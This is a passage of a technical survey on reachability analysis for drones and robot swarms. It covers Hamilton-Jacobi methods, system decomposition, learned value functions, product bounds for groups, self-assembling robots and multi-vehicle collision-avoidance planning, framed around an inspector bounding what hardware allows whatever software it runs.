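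A zonotope avoids wrapping here because its generators rotate exactly, but only if the computer never has to shorten the list of generators. For linear systems with fixed dynamics, Althoff and colleagues describe a way around this limit. The computer moves forward the starting set and, separately, the set of changes that the inputs can make in one step, and it keeps a running total of the input sets. Because it never moves this growing total, the work increases only in proportion to the number of steps and there is no wrapping.

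Reachable sets are harder to compute for nonlinear systems. A common approach replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation near the current set and treats the approximation error as an extra disturbance. If a drone's tilt stays within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, replacing the sine of the tilt with the tilt itself causes an error of less than 0.0002. At 0.5 radians, the error is about 0.02, over a hundred times larger. A wide set therefore creates a large error, which widens the set further. To limit this growth, analysts can split the set into smaller pieces or use curved representations such as polynomial zonotopes, but both require more computation.

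Most tools specialise in one class of system. Bansal and colleagues list SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA among the tools that check whether a forward reachable set touches the unsafe states. Althoff and colleagues refer readers to the yearly ARCH competition for current comparisons of verification tools. The type of dynamics matters a great deal in such comparisons, because the standard methods for linear systems typically fall short only beyond about 1,000 state variables, whereas a strongly nonlinear system can be difficult with far fewer.

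### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi methods turn the question "can the system reach the target?" into "how close can it get?" Let $g(x)$ be a function that is zero or negative exactly when the state $x$ is unsafe, such as the drone's distance from the edge of the crowd, counted as negative over the crowd. The value function gives the smallest $g$ that occurs during the remaining time $t$ if the controller and the disturbance both play as well as they can:

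$$V(t,x) = \sup_{u} \inf_{w} \min_{s \in [0,t]} g(x(s)).$$

The controller maximises this value to keep the drone away from the crowd, and the disturbance minimises it. If $V(t,x) \le 0$, the disturbance can force the drone over the crowd within time $t$. The states with $V \le 0$ form $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$, the set from which no controller can guarantee escape.

The value function solves a partial differential equation, in the form given by Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*:

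$$\max\big\{\, \partial_t V - H(x, \nabla V),\ V - g(x) \,\big\} = 0, \qquad V(0,x) = g(x),$$

$$H(x,p) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} p^{\top} f(x,u,w).$$

The Hamiltonian $H$ is the rate at which $V$ changes along the path when both sides choose their best input at that moment. The term $V - g$ keeps $V$ from rising above $g$, since a drone already over the crowd can't undo that by flying away.

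For the inspector's question about arbitrary software, the controller must also minimise. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use a minimum for any input when the question is whether some choice of that input leads to the target. With two minima, the states where $V \le 0$ form $\mathcal{B}_{\text{can}}$.

The inspector's first calculation shows the difference. A drone is $x$ metres from the crowd, flies at up to 15 metres per second through the air, and faces wind of up to 5 metres per second. If the controller and the wind both push the drone towards the crowd, the distance can shrink by 20 metres every second, so $V = x - 20t$. After ten seconds, $V \le 0$ for every starting distance up to 200 metres, matching the earlier bound. If the controller steers away from the crowd, the drone can always overcome the wind, so $V = x$ and $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$ contains only states where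 the drone is already at the crowd. If the wind could reach 20 metres per second, it could push the drone 5 metres closer every second even as the drone flew away at full speed, and $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$ would extend 50 metres from the crowd after ten seconds.

Few real systems have a formula like this, so the usual solver covers the state space with a grid. It sets $V$ to $g$ at every grid point, estimates the slope of $V$ from neighbouring points, and updates $V$ in small time steps. This handles nonlinear dynamics and sets of any shape. But numerical error can put the computed boundary on either side of the true one, so a grid solution is not guaranteed to be an outer bound.

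The main problem is the size of the grid. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions, enough for one drone's position and velocity, has $10^{12}$ points, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 8 terabytes. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) assumes about a millisecond of computing per grid point. At that rate, this grid would take more than 30 years. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) puts the practical limit of the standard method at about five dimensions, and every extra agent adds more dimensions.

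### Splitting one system into smaller ones

Some systems can be split into parts that need much smaller grids. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a car that moves at constant speed and whose only control is its turning rate. The car's state is two position coordinates and a heading. Each coordinate changes at a rate that depends only on the heading, so the model splits into two overlapping systems, one with the east-west position and heading, the other with the north-south position and heading. On a grid with 251 points per dimension, the full calculation took about 80 minutes, while the split one took about 30 seconds and gave an indistinguishable set.

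The main condition is that each part must be self-contained, meaning its motion depends only on its own state variables and inputs. The parts may share state variables, as the car's do, and sometimes inputs. Whether the combined answer is exact also depends on the question. The car avoids a square obstacle as long as at least one of its position coordinates is outside the obstacle's range. A collision is therefore unavoidable only if neither part can keep its coordinate out of range, and for a car without disturbances, combining the parts gives the exact set.

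The inspector's set $\mathcal{B}_{\text{can}}$ is harder to compute exactly one part at a time, because a hostile program must bring both coordinates into range with the same commands. If one part needs a left turn and the other a right turn, checking them separately counts the state as dangerous when it isn't. The result is still a safe outer bound, and it is exact if the parts share no inputs.

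Combining the parts without matching their times can also cause errors. The car might cross the obstacle's east-west range after two seconds and its north-south range after five, without ever touching the obstacle. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the parts at each moment before taking the union over time. For $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$, they prove that this union is complete if the set is non-empty at every moment up to the horizon. If the set is empty at some moment, the union may leave out dangerous states.

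Splitting the system saves the most computation for a ten-dimensional quadcopter model. Near a hover, the model splits into three parts that share no states, commands or wind components. Each of the two horizontal directions has a four-dimensional part (position, velocity, tilt and tilt rate), and the vertical direction has a two-dimensional part (height and vertical speed). With $N$ points per dimension, the computation falls from $O(N^{10})$ to $O(N^4 + N^4 + N^2)$. Herbert and colleagues report a drop from nearly $10^{17}$ grid points to about 6 million for each large part and 10,000 for the small one. On a 2015 laptop, each large part took about 1.6 hours and the small one less than 2 seconds.

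They then sped up updates by starting from the previous answer whenever the wind estimate changed, first on a coarse grid and then on a finer one. Updating one of the large parts took 42 seconds, compared with 1.6 hours to compute it from scratch.

This split is exact for the model, but the model assumes small tilt angles. In a steep dive or a hard turn, the same thrust controls both height and horizontal motion, so the parts are no longer independent. Because the software may command anything, including a dive, an inspector can't use the ten-dimensional result as a hardware envelope unless something keeps the drone near a hover.

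*Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (Li and Chen, 2019) handles systems without self-contained parts by treating each part's missing variables as disturbances. It limits the range of these variables using the sets computed at the same time for the other parts, and proves that the result is an outer bound. For a six-dimensional model of a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, computing time would grow with the fourth power of the number of points per dimension, and memory with the third power. With 100 points per dimension, this means about $10^8$ for time and $10^6$ for memory, instead of $10^{12}$ for each. The computed set is larger than the exact one, since the worst-case values of the missing variables may never occur together.

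### Learning the value function

An analyst can train a neural network to approximate $V$ instead of storing it on a grid. In DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, a network with adjustable weights $\theta$ takes a state and a time as input and returns an estimate $V_\theta$. Training doesn't require known values of $V$. The computer picks random states and times, inserts $V_\theta$ into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the residual, the amount by which the left-hand side differs from zero. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the memory and computation needed for training depend mainly on how complicated $V$ is, and much less on the number of dimensions.

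*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that the original training objective also had a term for the condition $V(0,x)=g(x)$. A later variant, ExactBC, defines $V_\theta$ as $g(x)$ plus $t$ times the network's output, so the condition always holds and the term is unnecessary.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach needs more and more training data to locate the boundary of a set as the system grows more complex. MADR, a 2025 successor to DeepReach, guides training with simulated flights against a disturbance chosen to cause a collision. It simulates them using model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and then replans. The closest approach in each flight gives the network an approximate value to learn from.

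DeepReach and MADR penalise positive and negative residuals equally, although only a positive residual can push $V_\theta$ above the true value and make an unsafe state look safe. Givens and colleagues therefore train their network, ConDR, to keep the residual a small margin $\epsilon$ below zero. They prove that an exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true value and at most $\epsilon t$ below it. They add another term to the training objective because the network could otherwise satisfy the one-sided penalty by classifying every state as unsafe.

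In a six-dimensional test by Givens and colleagues, one aircraft tries to avoid another, and the correct answer is known. DeepReach misclassified about 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR. They also used each network to decide when to override a simple controller. Starting from truly safe states, against an opponent trained to cause collisions, the aircraft collided in 9.8% of runs with DeepReach, 7.8% with ConDR, and 16% without any override. The exact value function and its best response should have prevented every collision. On a 13-dimensional quadcopter, ConDR reduced collisions from 8.5% to 5.2%, but nobody knows how many of the starting states were safe.

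A trained network can still give a guarantee that holds with certainty if an analyst can bound its error everywhere. Suppose the residual never exceeds $\delta$, and $V_\theta$ never exceeds $g$, at any state or time up to the horizon $T$. Then $V_\theta \le \delta T$ at every state in the true unsafe set, so enlarging the learned set to include all states that satisfy this inequality gives an outer bound.

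Givens and colleagues estimated $\delta$ from 200,000 random samples, which gives 99.9% confidence that the residual stays below $\delta$ on 99% of the sampled range of states and times. As they acknowledge, this does not make the enlarged set a certified outer bound. Errors could be much larger in the other 1%, and hostile software or a gust could push a drone into those states.

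## From one agent to a group: when individual bounds combine

A bound on one drone extends to a group of twenty with little extra work, provided that each drone's bound holds whatever the others do. Let $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_i(t)$ be an outer bound on the states that drone $i$ can be in at time $t$. The joint state of all $N$ drones then lies in the product of the individual sets, which contains every combination that takes one state from each set:

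$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{joint}}(t) \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{R}}_1(t) \times \widehat{\mathcal{R}}_2(t) \times \cdots \times \widehat{\mathcal{R}}_N(t).$$

The argument follows one drone, say drone 7, through any flight of the whole group. Its motors carry out some sequence of commands while the air around it moves in some way. The commands may come from its own program, another drone or a planner directing all twenty, but they are within the limits of drone 7's motors, and its bound covers every such sequence. So drone 7 is inside its own set at time $t$. The same argument applies to the other nineteen, so the joint state is in the product. Because the argument doesn't depend on why a command was given, it also covers group behaviour that nobody designed.

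*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves results about connected systems in the same two steps, first for each subsystem and then for the whole. It relies on products preserving set inclusion, so an analyst can compute each drone's outer bound separately, and the product of those bounds will still be an outer bound for the group.

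Coordination therefore can't enlarge the set. A planner that directs all twenty drones can only choose among commands that each drone could have carried out anyway. It can, however, pick out harmful combinations. For example, it could bring all twenty drones over the same spot together on every flight, which would almost never happen if they wandered at random. The product is the same whether or not the drones coordinate, because it contains no probabilities.

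The product may also contain combinations that can't occur. Drones flying side by side feel nearly the same wind, but the product includes cases where a gust pushes one east while another pushes its neighbour west. Timing information is also lost if the individual sets cover an interval of time, as with the car that Chen and colleagues split into parts. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two robots whose internal clocks run at the same speed, one starting at 0 and the other at ½. When the second clock reaches 1, the first must read ½. But if each clock's set covers the whole period, the product includes states where the second reads 1 and the first reads anything from 0 to ½. Schupp and colleagues recover the lost relation by adding elapsed time to each robot's state and combining only states with matching times.

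### Twenty drones and 190 pairs

Suppose the inspector's twenty drones are the example drones from earlier, with a top speed of 10 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. They hover in four rows of five, 55 metres apart, in still air, and stay at one height. For simplicity, we treat each drone as a point.

Twenty drones make $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs. If two drones start a distance $d_{ij}$ apart and each can move at most $r(t)$, their separation at time $t$ is at least

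$$d_{ij} - 2r(t).$$

No two drones can meet before 3.75 seconds, when $r(t)$ reaches 27.5 metres. To find how many drones could gather at one point, the analyst counts the circles of radius $r(t)$ that contain it.

| Time | Radius for each drone | Pairs that could meet | Most drones at one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 s | 30 m | 31 | 2 |
| 10 s | 90 m | 156 | 12 |
| 15 s | 140 m | 190 | 20 |

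At 4 seconds, each of the 31 neighbouring pairs could meet, but no three drones could. Checking only pairs would miss this difference. The number of drones that could meet also depends on the location. At 10 seconds, twelve could be at a point near the middle of the grid, but only three could be over a spectator standing 40 metres out from the middle of a long side.

Wind of up to 5 metres per second raises each drone's reachable radius at 4 seconds from 30 to 50 metres, and the number of pairs that could meet from 31 to 55. If the wind is the same everywhere, it moves all the drones equally and the number stays at 31. An inspector who uses the lower figure has to justify assuming that the wind is uniform.

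Planners for automated vehicles sort pairs in much the same way. *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2025) considers two vehicles together only if their reachable sets intersect at some time step within the planning horizon. With a four-second horizon, that rule would exclude 159 of the inspector's 190 pairs. In *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), agents exchange reachable sets, and each receiver computes the smallest possible distance over the period both sets cover, after shortening that period to allow for clock errors. If the receiver can't rule out a collision, it records the result as uncertain. The agents in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) send boxes, which take little computation to compare.

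These calculations assume that both drones in a pair may fly anywhere. If the inspector trusts one of them to steer away, the dangerous set shrinks to the states from which that drone can't escape, and its current speed starts to matter. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) computes this set for two quadrotors. The set is larger when the evading quadrotor is close to its speed limit, because it is less able to get out of the way.

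Area has two meanings here, and the numbers differ a lot. The area that some drone could be over at 4 seconds is the union of the twenty circles, about 54,000 square metres. The area the group could photograph in that time is much smaller, because each drone flies only one path. If each camera sees a circle of radius $s$ and each path is at most $L$ metres long, the total is at most

$$N(\pi s^2 + 2sL).$$

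With $s = 5$ and $L = 30$ metres, that comes to about 7,600 square metres.

The group's payload and impact energy are sums over its drones, so their maximum over the product is the sum of the individual maxima. Suppose each drone weighs 2 kilograms and can carry another half a kilogram. Twenty drones can then bring 10 kilograms of separate parcels to the middle of the grid within 15 seconds. A loaded drone at 10 metres per second has 125 joules of kinetic energy, so the three that could reach the spectator have 375 joules between them. If the drones may dive, each has about 1,100 joules at the speed of nearly 30 metres per second calculated earlier for a 40-metre drop.

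### When agents change each other's limits

The payload calculation covers twenty half-kilogram parcels, but it can't show whether the drones could lift one ten-kilogram crate. Lifting a crate together physically connects the drones, so each drone's motion depends on the pull of the others. The individual bounds no longer hold "whatever the others do", so the proof fails. The drones are no longer self-contained in the sense that Chen and colleagues require.

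Mondada, Bonani and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Superlinear Physical Performances in a SWARM-BOT* (2005). They used s-bots, tracked robots about 12 centimetres across that can grip one another to form a connected group called a swarm-bot. They linked up to five s-bots in a chain and tested how wide a gap the chain could cross, how high a step it could climb and how hard it could pull. The pulling figures in the table are averages of three tests on one of four ground surfaces.

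| Linked robots | Widest gap | Highest step | Pulling force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 cm | 1.5 cm | 2.65 N |
| 2 | 9 cm | 4.5 cm | 6.75 N |
| 3 | 18 cm | 10 cm | 11.4 N |
| 4 | 22 cm | 14 cm | 15.1 N |
| 5 | 22 cm | 16 cm | 18.5 N |

A product of single-robot bounds would wrongly imply that no number of robots could cross a 10-centimetre gap. Multiplying one robot's performance by the number of robots doesn't give a safe bound either. It predicts that three robots can cross a 12-centimetre gap and four can climb a 6-centimetre step, but they crossed 18 centimetres and climbed 14. Mondada and colleagues attribute the extra performance to the mechanics of the chain. When a single s-bot pulls a load, it tips so that only the front of its tracks grips the ground, while two linked robots hold each other level.

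The gains stop when parts reach their strength limits. The width of gap a chain can cross levels off at 22 centimetres because a gripper can't support more than two robots hanging over the edge. With more than five robots, the pull could break the chain or the first robot's gripper. On one surface, three linked robots pulled less than three times as hard as one. An operator controlled the robots remotely in the pulling and step tests, and the researchers assembled the chains by hand for the gap test. A hardware bound has to cover any source of commands, including a skilled operator, so this human help isn't the weakness it would be in a test of autonomy.

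In later experiments the robots linked up by themselves. O'Grady, Groß and colleagues (2010), in *Self-assembly strategies in a group of autonomous mobile robots*, tested them on a hill 6.5 centimetres high. A single robot toppled backwards in all 60 trials, and changing its speed didn't help. Two linked robots got over in 21 of 60 trials. In groups of three, 147 of 180 robots got over. The researchers then programmed pairs to back away and turn if they met the slope at a bad angle, and the pairs succeeded in all 60 trials.

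Linking the robots made the far side of the hill reachable. The better program raised the success rate from 35% to 100%, but it did not change what two linked robots could physically do, since some pairs had already crossed without it. O'Grady and colleagues also ran a single trial in which three linked robots crossed a 10-centimetre hole that one robot would have fallen into.

*Cooperation Through Self-Assembly in Multi-Robot Systems* (Tuci, Groß and colleagues, 2006) describes an object weighing 2.31 kilograms that took at least four s-bots to move. Testing the robots one at a time would give each a payload of zero for this object, and those payloads would add up to zero even though a group could move it. All six robots connected in 26 of 30 trials, and in 25 of those they brought the object to the target. They moved it at 8.2 centimetres per second on average, about eight times as fast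 as four robots arranged in a star around it. *Towards group transport by swarms of robots* (Groß and Dorigo, 2009) reports that groups of up to 16 robots could move even heavier objects.

Agents can extend each other's limits in less visible ways. On one battery, the example drone can fly up to 4.5 kilometres in still air. If the drones can swap batteries or recharge each other, one drone could use the energy of all twenty, so the safe upper bound on its range becomes 90 kilometres. Relaying radio messages extends the distance at which someone can control a drone. If each radio reaches one kilometre, an operator could control the farthest drone in a line of twenty from 20 kilometres away.

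### Adding coupling to the individual bounds

To repair the product rule, the analyst adds the influence of the other agents to each agent's equation of motion as one more disturbance:

$$\dot{x}_i = f_i(x_i, u_i, w_i, z_i), \qquad z_i(t) \in \mathcal{Z}_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the effect of the other agents on agent $i$, such as the pull of a cable or the air pushed down by a drone overhead. If $\mathcal{Z}_i$ contains every effect they could have, the bound on agent $i$ again holds whatever they do, by the same proof. Li and Chen treated missing variables this way when they split one vehicle's dynamics. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016) uses a simpler version that lets those variables take any value in the region under study, which makes the disturbance larger.

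Suppose a cable that snaps at 4 newtons connects two of the drones. Without a payload, each drone weighs 2 kilograms, so the cable can add up to 2 metres per second squared to its acceleration. After one second from rest, the radius of its reachable set is 3.5 metres instead of 2.5. Unconnected drones hovering 6 metres apart can't collide within that second, but the larger radius doesn't rule out a collision between connected ones. The new bound is loose because a real cable pulls the two drones towards each other with equal force, whereas the product of their reachable sets allows it to pull both of them east. Over longer times, the analyst would also have to raise the top speed, since a towed drone may fly faster than its own motors could drive it.

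The cable's breaking strength gives a limit on $\mathcal{Z}_i$ that doesn't depend on where the drones are. The agents' equations in *Abstractions of Varying Decentralization Degree for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) include a similar limit. Each follower moves towards a neighbour at a speed that depends on the distance between them but never exceeds a constant $\rho$.

An analyst can easily take the wrong strength from a data sheet. Tuci and colleagues list the force of the s-bot's gripper as 14.72 newtons, yet Mondada and colleagues measured chains of five s-bots pulling with 15 to 23.5 newtons, depending on the ground. The listed figure is presumably the gripper's closing force, which is lower than the load it can hold before it slips or breaks. Using 14.72 newtons as the limit on the pull between two robots would give a reachable set that leaves out motion the robots have already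 shown.

Often the influence does depend on the neighbours' states, and the calculation becomes circular, because agent 1's bound needs agent 2's and agent 2's needs agent 1's. *Compositional Synthesis of Decentralized Robust Set-Invariance Controllers for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2019) starts from assumed sets $\mathcal{X}_j$ for every agent's states and $\mathcal{U}_j$ for its inputs. The total disturbance on agent $i$ is then

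$$\bigoplus_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\mathcal{X}_j \ \oplus\ \bigoplus_{j \neq i} B_{ij}\,\mathcal{U}_j \ \oplus\ \mathcal{D}_i,$$

where the matrices $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe how strongly agent $j$'s state and input act on agent $i$, and $\mathcal{D}_i$ is its own disturbance, such as wind. All these sets are zonotopes, so adding them only means joining their lists of generators. The algorithm next looks for a controller that keeps each agent within its assumed set despite this disturbance. If it succeeds for every agent, the assumptions support one another, and it can repeat the calculation with smaller sets. The result holds only while the agents run those controllers, so it isn't a hardware envelope.

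A bounded push is a poor model for some kinds of cooperation. Two linked s-bots, for example, stay upright on a slope because their combined base is longer, so it is simpler to model them as one larger machine with its own limits. The analyst then has to cover every way the group might link up. Twenty distinguishable drones can divide into connected groups in over 50 trillion ways, but if the drones are identical, only the group sizes matter, and there are 627 combinations. An inspector can often avoid this work by examining the hardware. Drones that have no hooks, grippers or charging contacts, and carry nothing that could serve as a tow line, can't link up in these ways whatever software they run.

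### Emergent behaviour

Schupp and colleagues call a group's behaviour emergent if it results from local interactions between members, nobody explicitly programmed it, and an observer considers it interesting by some measure. The product covers all emergent motion because its proof applies to any commands the drones carry out. If twenty drones following simple avoidance rules unexpectedly bunch up over an exit, the product already includes that arrangement.

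Showing that an emergent behaviour will occur requires a model of the controllers. Schupp and colleagues studied robots that flash a light at the end of each cycle of an internal clock. Each flash moves the other robots' clocks forward, and eventually all the robots flash together. They proved this for up to 280 robots with exactly known starting clock values. When the starting values could vary by even a hundredth of a cycle, the analysis still succeeded for two robots but timed out for three.

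*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2018) avoids tracking the whole group. Its robots can't communicate and see only their nearest neighbours. Each robot has a list of local arrangements in which it should stay put, and an automatic check shows that all the robots can be in such arrangements at the same time only when the swarm has formed the intended pattern. The paper also proves that the robots never collide or split into separate groups, provided that each one can tell when a neighbour is moving and waits for it to stop. These proofs are possible because patterns, collisions and splits can all be described in terms of the robots' positions.

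Some hazards depend on things that the drones' state doesn't include. For example, whether the crowd would panic at the sight of the drones depends on the people, so no reachable set for the drones alone contains that information. By contrast, an inspector who thinks to check can work out from the drones' positions and velocities whether they could block an exit.

Finding such hazards is a separate task, and *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a six-stage process for it. Its example is a swarm that stores and returns coats at public events. The process starts with hazards to the whole swarm, such as blocked paths, and turns them into numerical requirements. For instance, the swarm should have less than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be outside the delivery area and not have moved for over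 10 seconds. Without faults, the robots together should come within 2 metres of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds. Further requirements limit how much worse these figures may get if, say, 10% of the robots lose communication.

A hardware bound can establish only some of these requirements. The robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest, and motors that can't reach that speed would guarantee this for any software. The limit of less than one collision a day concerns frequency, so a reachable set can prove it only by ruling out such collisions altogether. No hardware bound can prove the requirement about stationary robots, because the bound has to cover every program, including one that leaves every robot parked in a doorway.

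Abeywickrama and colleagues had one safety engineer review the requirements and checked all but one of them in a simulation of a 4-by-4-metre laboratory arena, though the cloakroom is meant for events with 50 to 10,000 guests. They don't report how often the simulated robots collided or blocked a path, and they leave a worked example of the entire process to future work. They also expect some differences between the tests and everyday use to remain after all six stages, and ask developers to log the ones they anticipate.

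## Methods that avoid computing the full joint state

The product of individual bounds shows where twenty drones could go, but not whether their controllers can keep them apart, because that depends on how each drone responds to the others. Checking this directly requires the joint state, which has 120 variables. A grid with 100 points per variable would have $10^{240}$ points, more than any computer could store. Researchers avoid this by assuming some structure in how the agents move or interact, then computing small sets and combining them. Most of these methods also assume that the agents run known controllers, so their results don't hold for arbitrary software.

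### Avoiding collisions pair by pair

In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) compute $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$ for one pair of vehicles at a time from their motion limits and the pair's danger zone, treating the second vehicle as hostile. Only the relative position and heading matter, so for vehicles that fly at constant speed and steer by turning, the grid has three dimensions instead of six. The value function gives a safety level $s_{ij}$, and while it is positive, vehicle $i$ can avoid vehicle $j$ whatever $j$ does.

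This guarantee covers only one opponent, since the best turn away from one vehicle may lead into another. An optimisation with yes-or-no variables therefore decides who avoids whom. Let $a_{ij}=1$ if vehicle $i$ has to avoid vehicle $j$, and $a_{ij}=0$ otherwise:

$$\max \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_{ij}+a_{ji}\le 1, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij}\le 1.$$

The first constraint prevents both vehicles in a pair from using their manoeuvres to avoid each other. The second is needed because a vehicle can be sure of avoiding only one other. The rewards $c_{ij}$ depend on the safety levels, and a pair that is far apart gets a reward of −1, so the program does not assign either vehicle to avoid the other.

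Three vehicles form three pairs, so they can cover every pair if vehicle 1 avoids 2, vehicle 2 avoids 3, and vehicle 3 avoids 1. When all three are close together, the rewards for these assignments are 36, 25 and 16, and the rewards for the opposite direction are 4, 1 and 9. Any plan that stops vehicle 1 from avoiding vehicle 2 yields at most 34, less than the 36 from that assignment alone. Similar arguments fix the other two assignments. If $s_{12}$, $s_{23}$ and $s_{31}$ are all non-negative at the start, they stay non-negative, and no vehicle enters another's danger zone.

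The direction of avoidance has to stay fixed because the safety level isn't symmetric. While vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, $s_{12}$ stays positive, but $s_{21}$ may turn negative because vehicle 2 isn't avoiding vehicle 1. If vehicle 2 took over the avoidance at that point, neither vehicle would be guaranteed to avoid a collision.

The proof doesn't extend to four vehicles, which form six pairs but can make only four assignments. Twenty drones could cover at most 20 of their 190 pairs at once. In simulations with up to eight vehicles, the program did better than a simpler rule under which each vehicle avoids the one that threatens it most, but Chen and colleagues give no hard guarantee for more than three.

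*Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (Shih and El Ghaoui, 2021) extends a guarantee for a few vehicles to any number by grouping vehicles into clusters. All members of a cluster start with the same heading and speed, outside one another's danger zones, and then carry out identical commands. If their motion doesn't depend on where they are, the distances between them never change. Each cluster then behaves like one large vehicle, so any method that keeps $K$ vehicles apart can keep $K$ clusters apart if the danger zones are enlarged to account for the clusters' size. For example, if drones must stay 5 metres apart and every drone is within 10 metres of its cluster's centre, the centres of two clusters must stay 25 metres apart.

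The method takes as input a list of targets for each vehicle, such as delivery addresses. A second integer program assigns vehicles to clusters so that the busiest cluster has as few targets as possible. Every vehicle has to fly to all its cluster's targets, including those that only other vehicles in the cluster need to visit. Shih and El Ghaoui demonstrate the method in a simulation with 15 vehicles.

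The model has no wind, and the proof requires the members of a cluster to move identically. If the wind on two drones differs by half a metre per second, a 10-metre gap between them can shrink to 5 metres in ten seconds. The drones would have to correct for this separately, so they would no longer be carrying out identical commands.

### Reserving space in order of priority

Sequential planning lets vehicles fly separate routes. Chen, Fisac and colleagues (2014), in *Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems*, put the vehicles in a strict order of priority. The first plans its route as if it were alone. The second treats the first as a moving obstacle, the third treats the first two as moving obstacles, and so on. Vehicle $i$ must therefore stay out of

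$$\mathcal{G}_i(t) = \mathcal{O}_i^{\text{static}} \cup \bigcup_{j<i} \mathcal{O}_i^{j}(t),$$

where $\mathcal{O}_i^{\text{static}}$ contains fixed obstacles such as tall buildings, and $\mathcal{O}_i^{j}(t)$ contains the states in which vehicle $i$ would be too close to vehicle $j$ at time $t$.

The inputs are each vehicle's dynamics, starting state, destination and scheduled arrival time. The algorithm works backwards from the destination to compute all states from which the vehicle can still arrive on time without entering $\mathcal{G}_i$. This set also gives the latest possible departure time and the commands to follow. A vehicle with low priority may have to leave early to get round the others, but it can always find a plan this way if it is not already in the air.

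For vehicles with three state variables and 100 grid points per variable, planning for twenty vehicles takes twenty computations on grids of a million points each. A single grid for the joint state would have $10^{120}$ points. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of vehicles but exponentially with the number of state variables per vehicle, so the vehicle model has to stay simple.

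Drones cannot be guaranteed to follow an exact route in wind, so each one reserves a moving region around its planned position. Suppose wind can push each drone up to 3 metres off its route, and drones must stay 5 metres apart. Their planned positions must then always be at least $3+3+5=11$ metres apart. Chen, Bansal and colleagues (2017) simulated such plans over San Francisco and part of the surrounding Bay Area in *Provably Safe and Robust Drone Routing via Sequential Path Planning*. Drones with the same origin and destination either followed one route at different times or flew different routes at the same time. Lanes formed without anyone designing them, and their number and spacing depended on the wind. In flight, each drone corrected for wind without contacting the others.

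The plan works only if the vehicles follow it. Bansal, Chen and Tomlin (2017), in *Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder*, consider an outside vehicle that may be hostile. An earlier method could handle one such intruder, but in the worst case it then had to compute a new plan for every vehicle during the flight. The newer method limits the number of vehicles that have to replan, regardless of fleet size.

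The method first computes a separation region around each vehicle, outside which the vehicle can ignore the intruder. It then keeps a buffer between the separation regions of any two vehicles, wide enough that the intruder needs a known minimum time to cross it. An intruder that stays for 10 seconds and needs more than 5 seconds to cross a buffer can force one vehicle to swerve immediately and a second after crossing one buffer, but it runs out of time before it reaches a third. A planner with less computing power can choose wider buffers, which take up more airspace.

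The largest case here is a simulation of fifty vehicles in an urban environment. The guarantee assumes at most one intruder at a time, known limits on its motion, and some means of removing it within the stated time. Bansal and colleagues suggest dividing a large airspace into regions small enough that a second intruder in any one is unlikely. This might be reasonable for stray hobby drones, but not for the inspector's twenty drones if they share software, because a single flaw could turn all of them into intruders at once.

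### Computing sets over a communication network

These planners assume that someone knows how every vehicle moves. In a mixed fleet, operators may not want to share their models. Thapliyal, Clarke and Hwang (2024), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Computation of Reachable Sets for Multi-Agent Systems*, let each agent compute its own reachable set from its private model and messages from its neighbours in a communication network. The agents have linear dynamics and steer by their neighbours' states:

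$$\dot{x}_i = A_i x_i + B_i u_i + B_{1,i} w_i, \qquad u_i = K_{ii}x_i + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} K_{ij}(x_i - x_j).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the list of agent $i$'s neighbours, the matrices $K$ set how strongly agent $i$ reacts to its own state and its neighbours' states, and $w_i$ is an unknown input of limited size. Only agent $i$ knows $A_i$ and $B_i$. The agents' reachable sets depend on one another. The algorithm approximates these sets by polytopes and splits the work into smaller problems that the agents solve locally. Thapliyal and colleagues prove that the computation converges for a fixed, connected network and for some networks that change over time.

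A central computer with all the matrices could stack the equations into one linear system. For twenty drones with six variables each, that system would have 120 variables, which standard linear methods can easily handle. The main benefits of the distributed version are therefore privacy and a smaller load on each agent's processor. The paper's results are proofs, and it has no experiments to show how many rounds of messages a real fleet needs. Because the matrices $K$ describe known controllers, the sets exclude behaviour that different software could produce.

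### Expanding only the combinations of modes that occur

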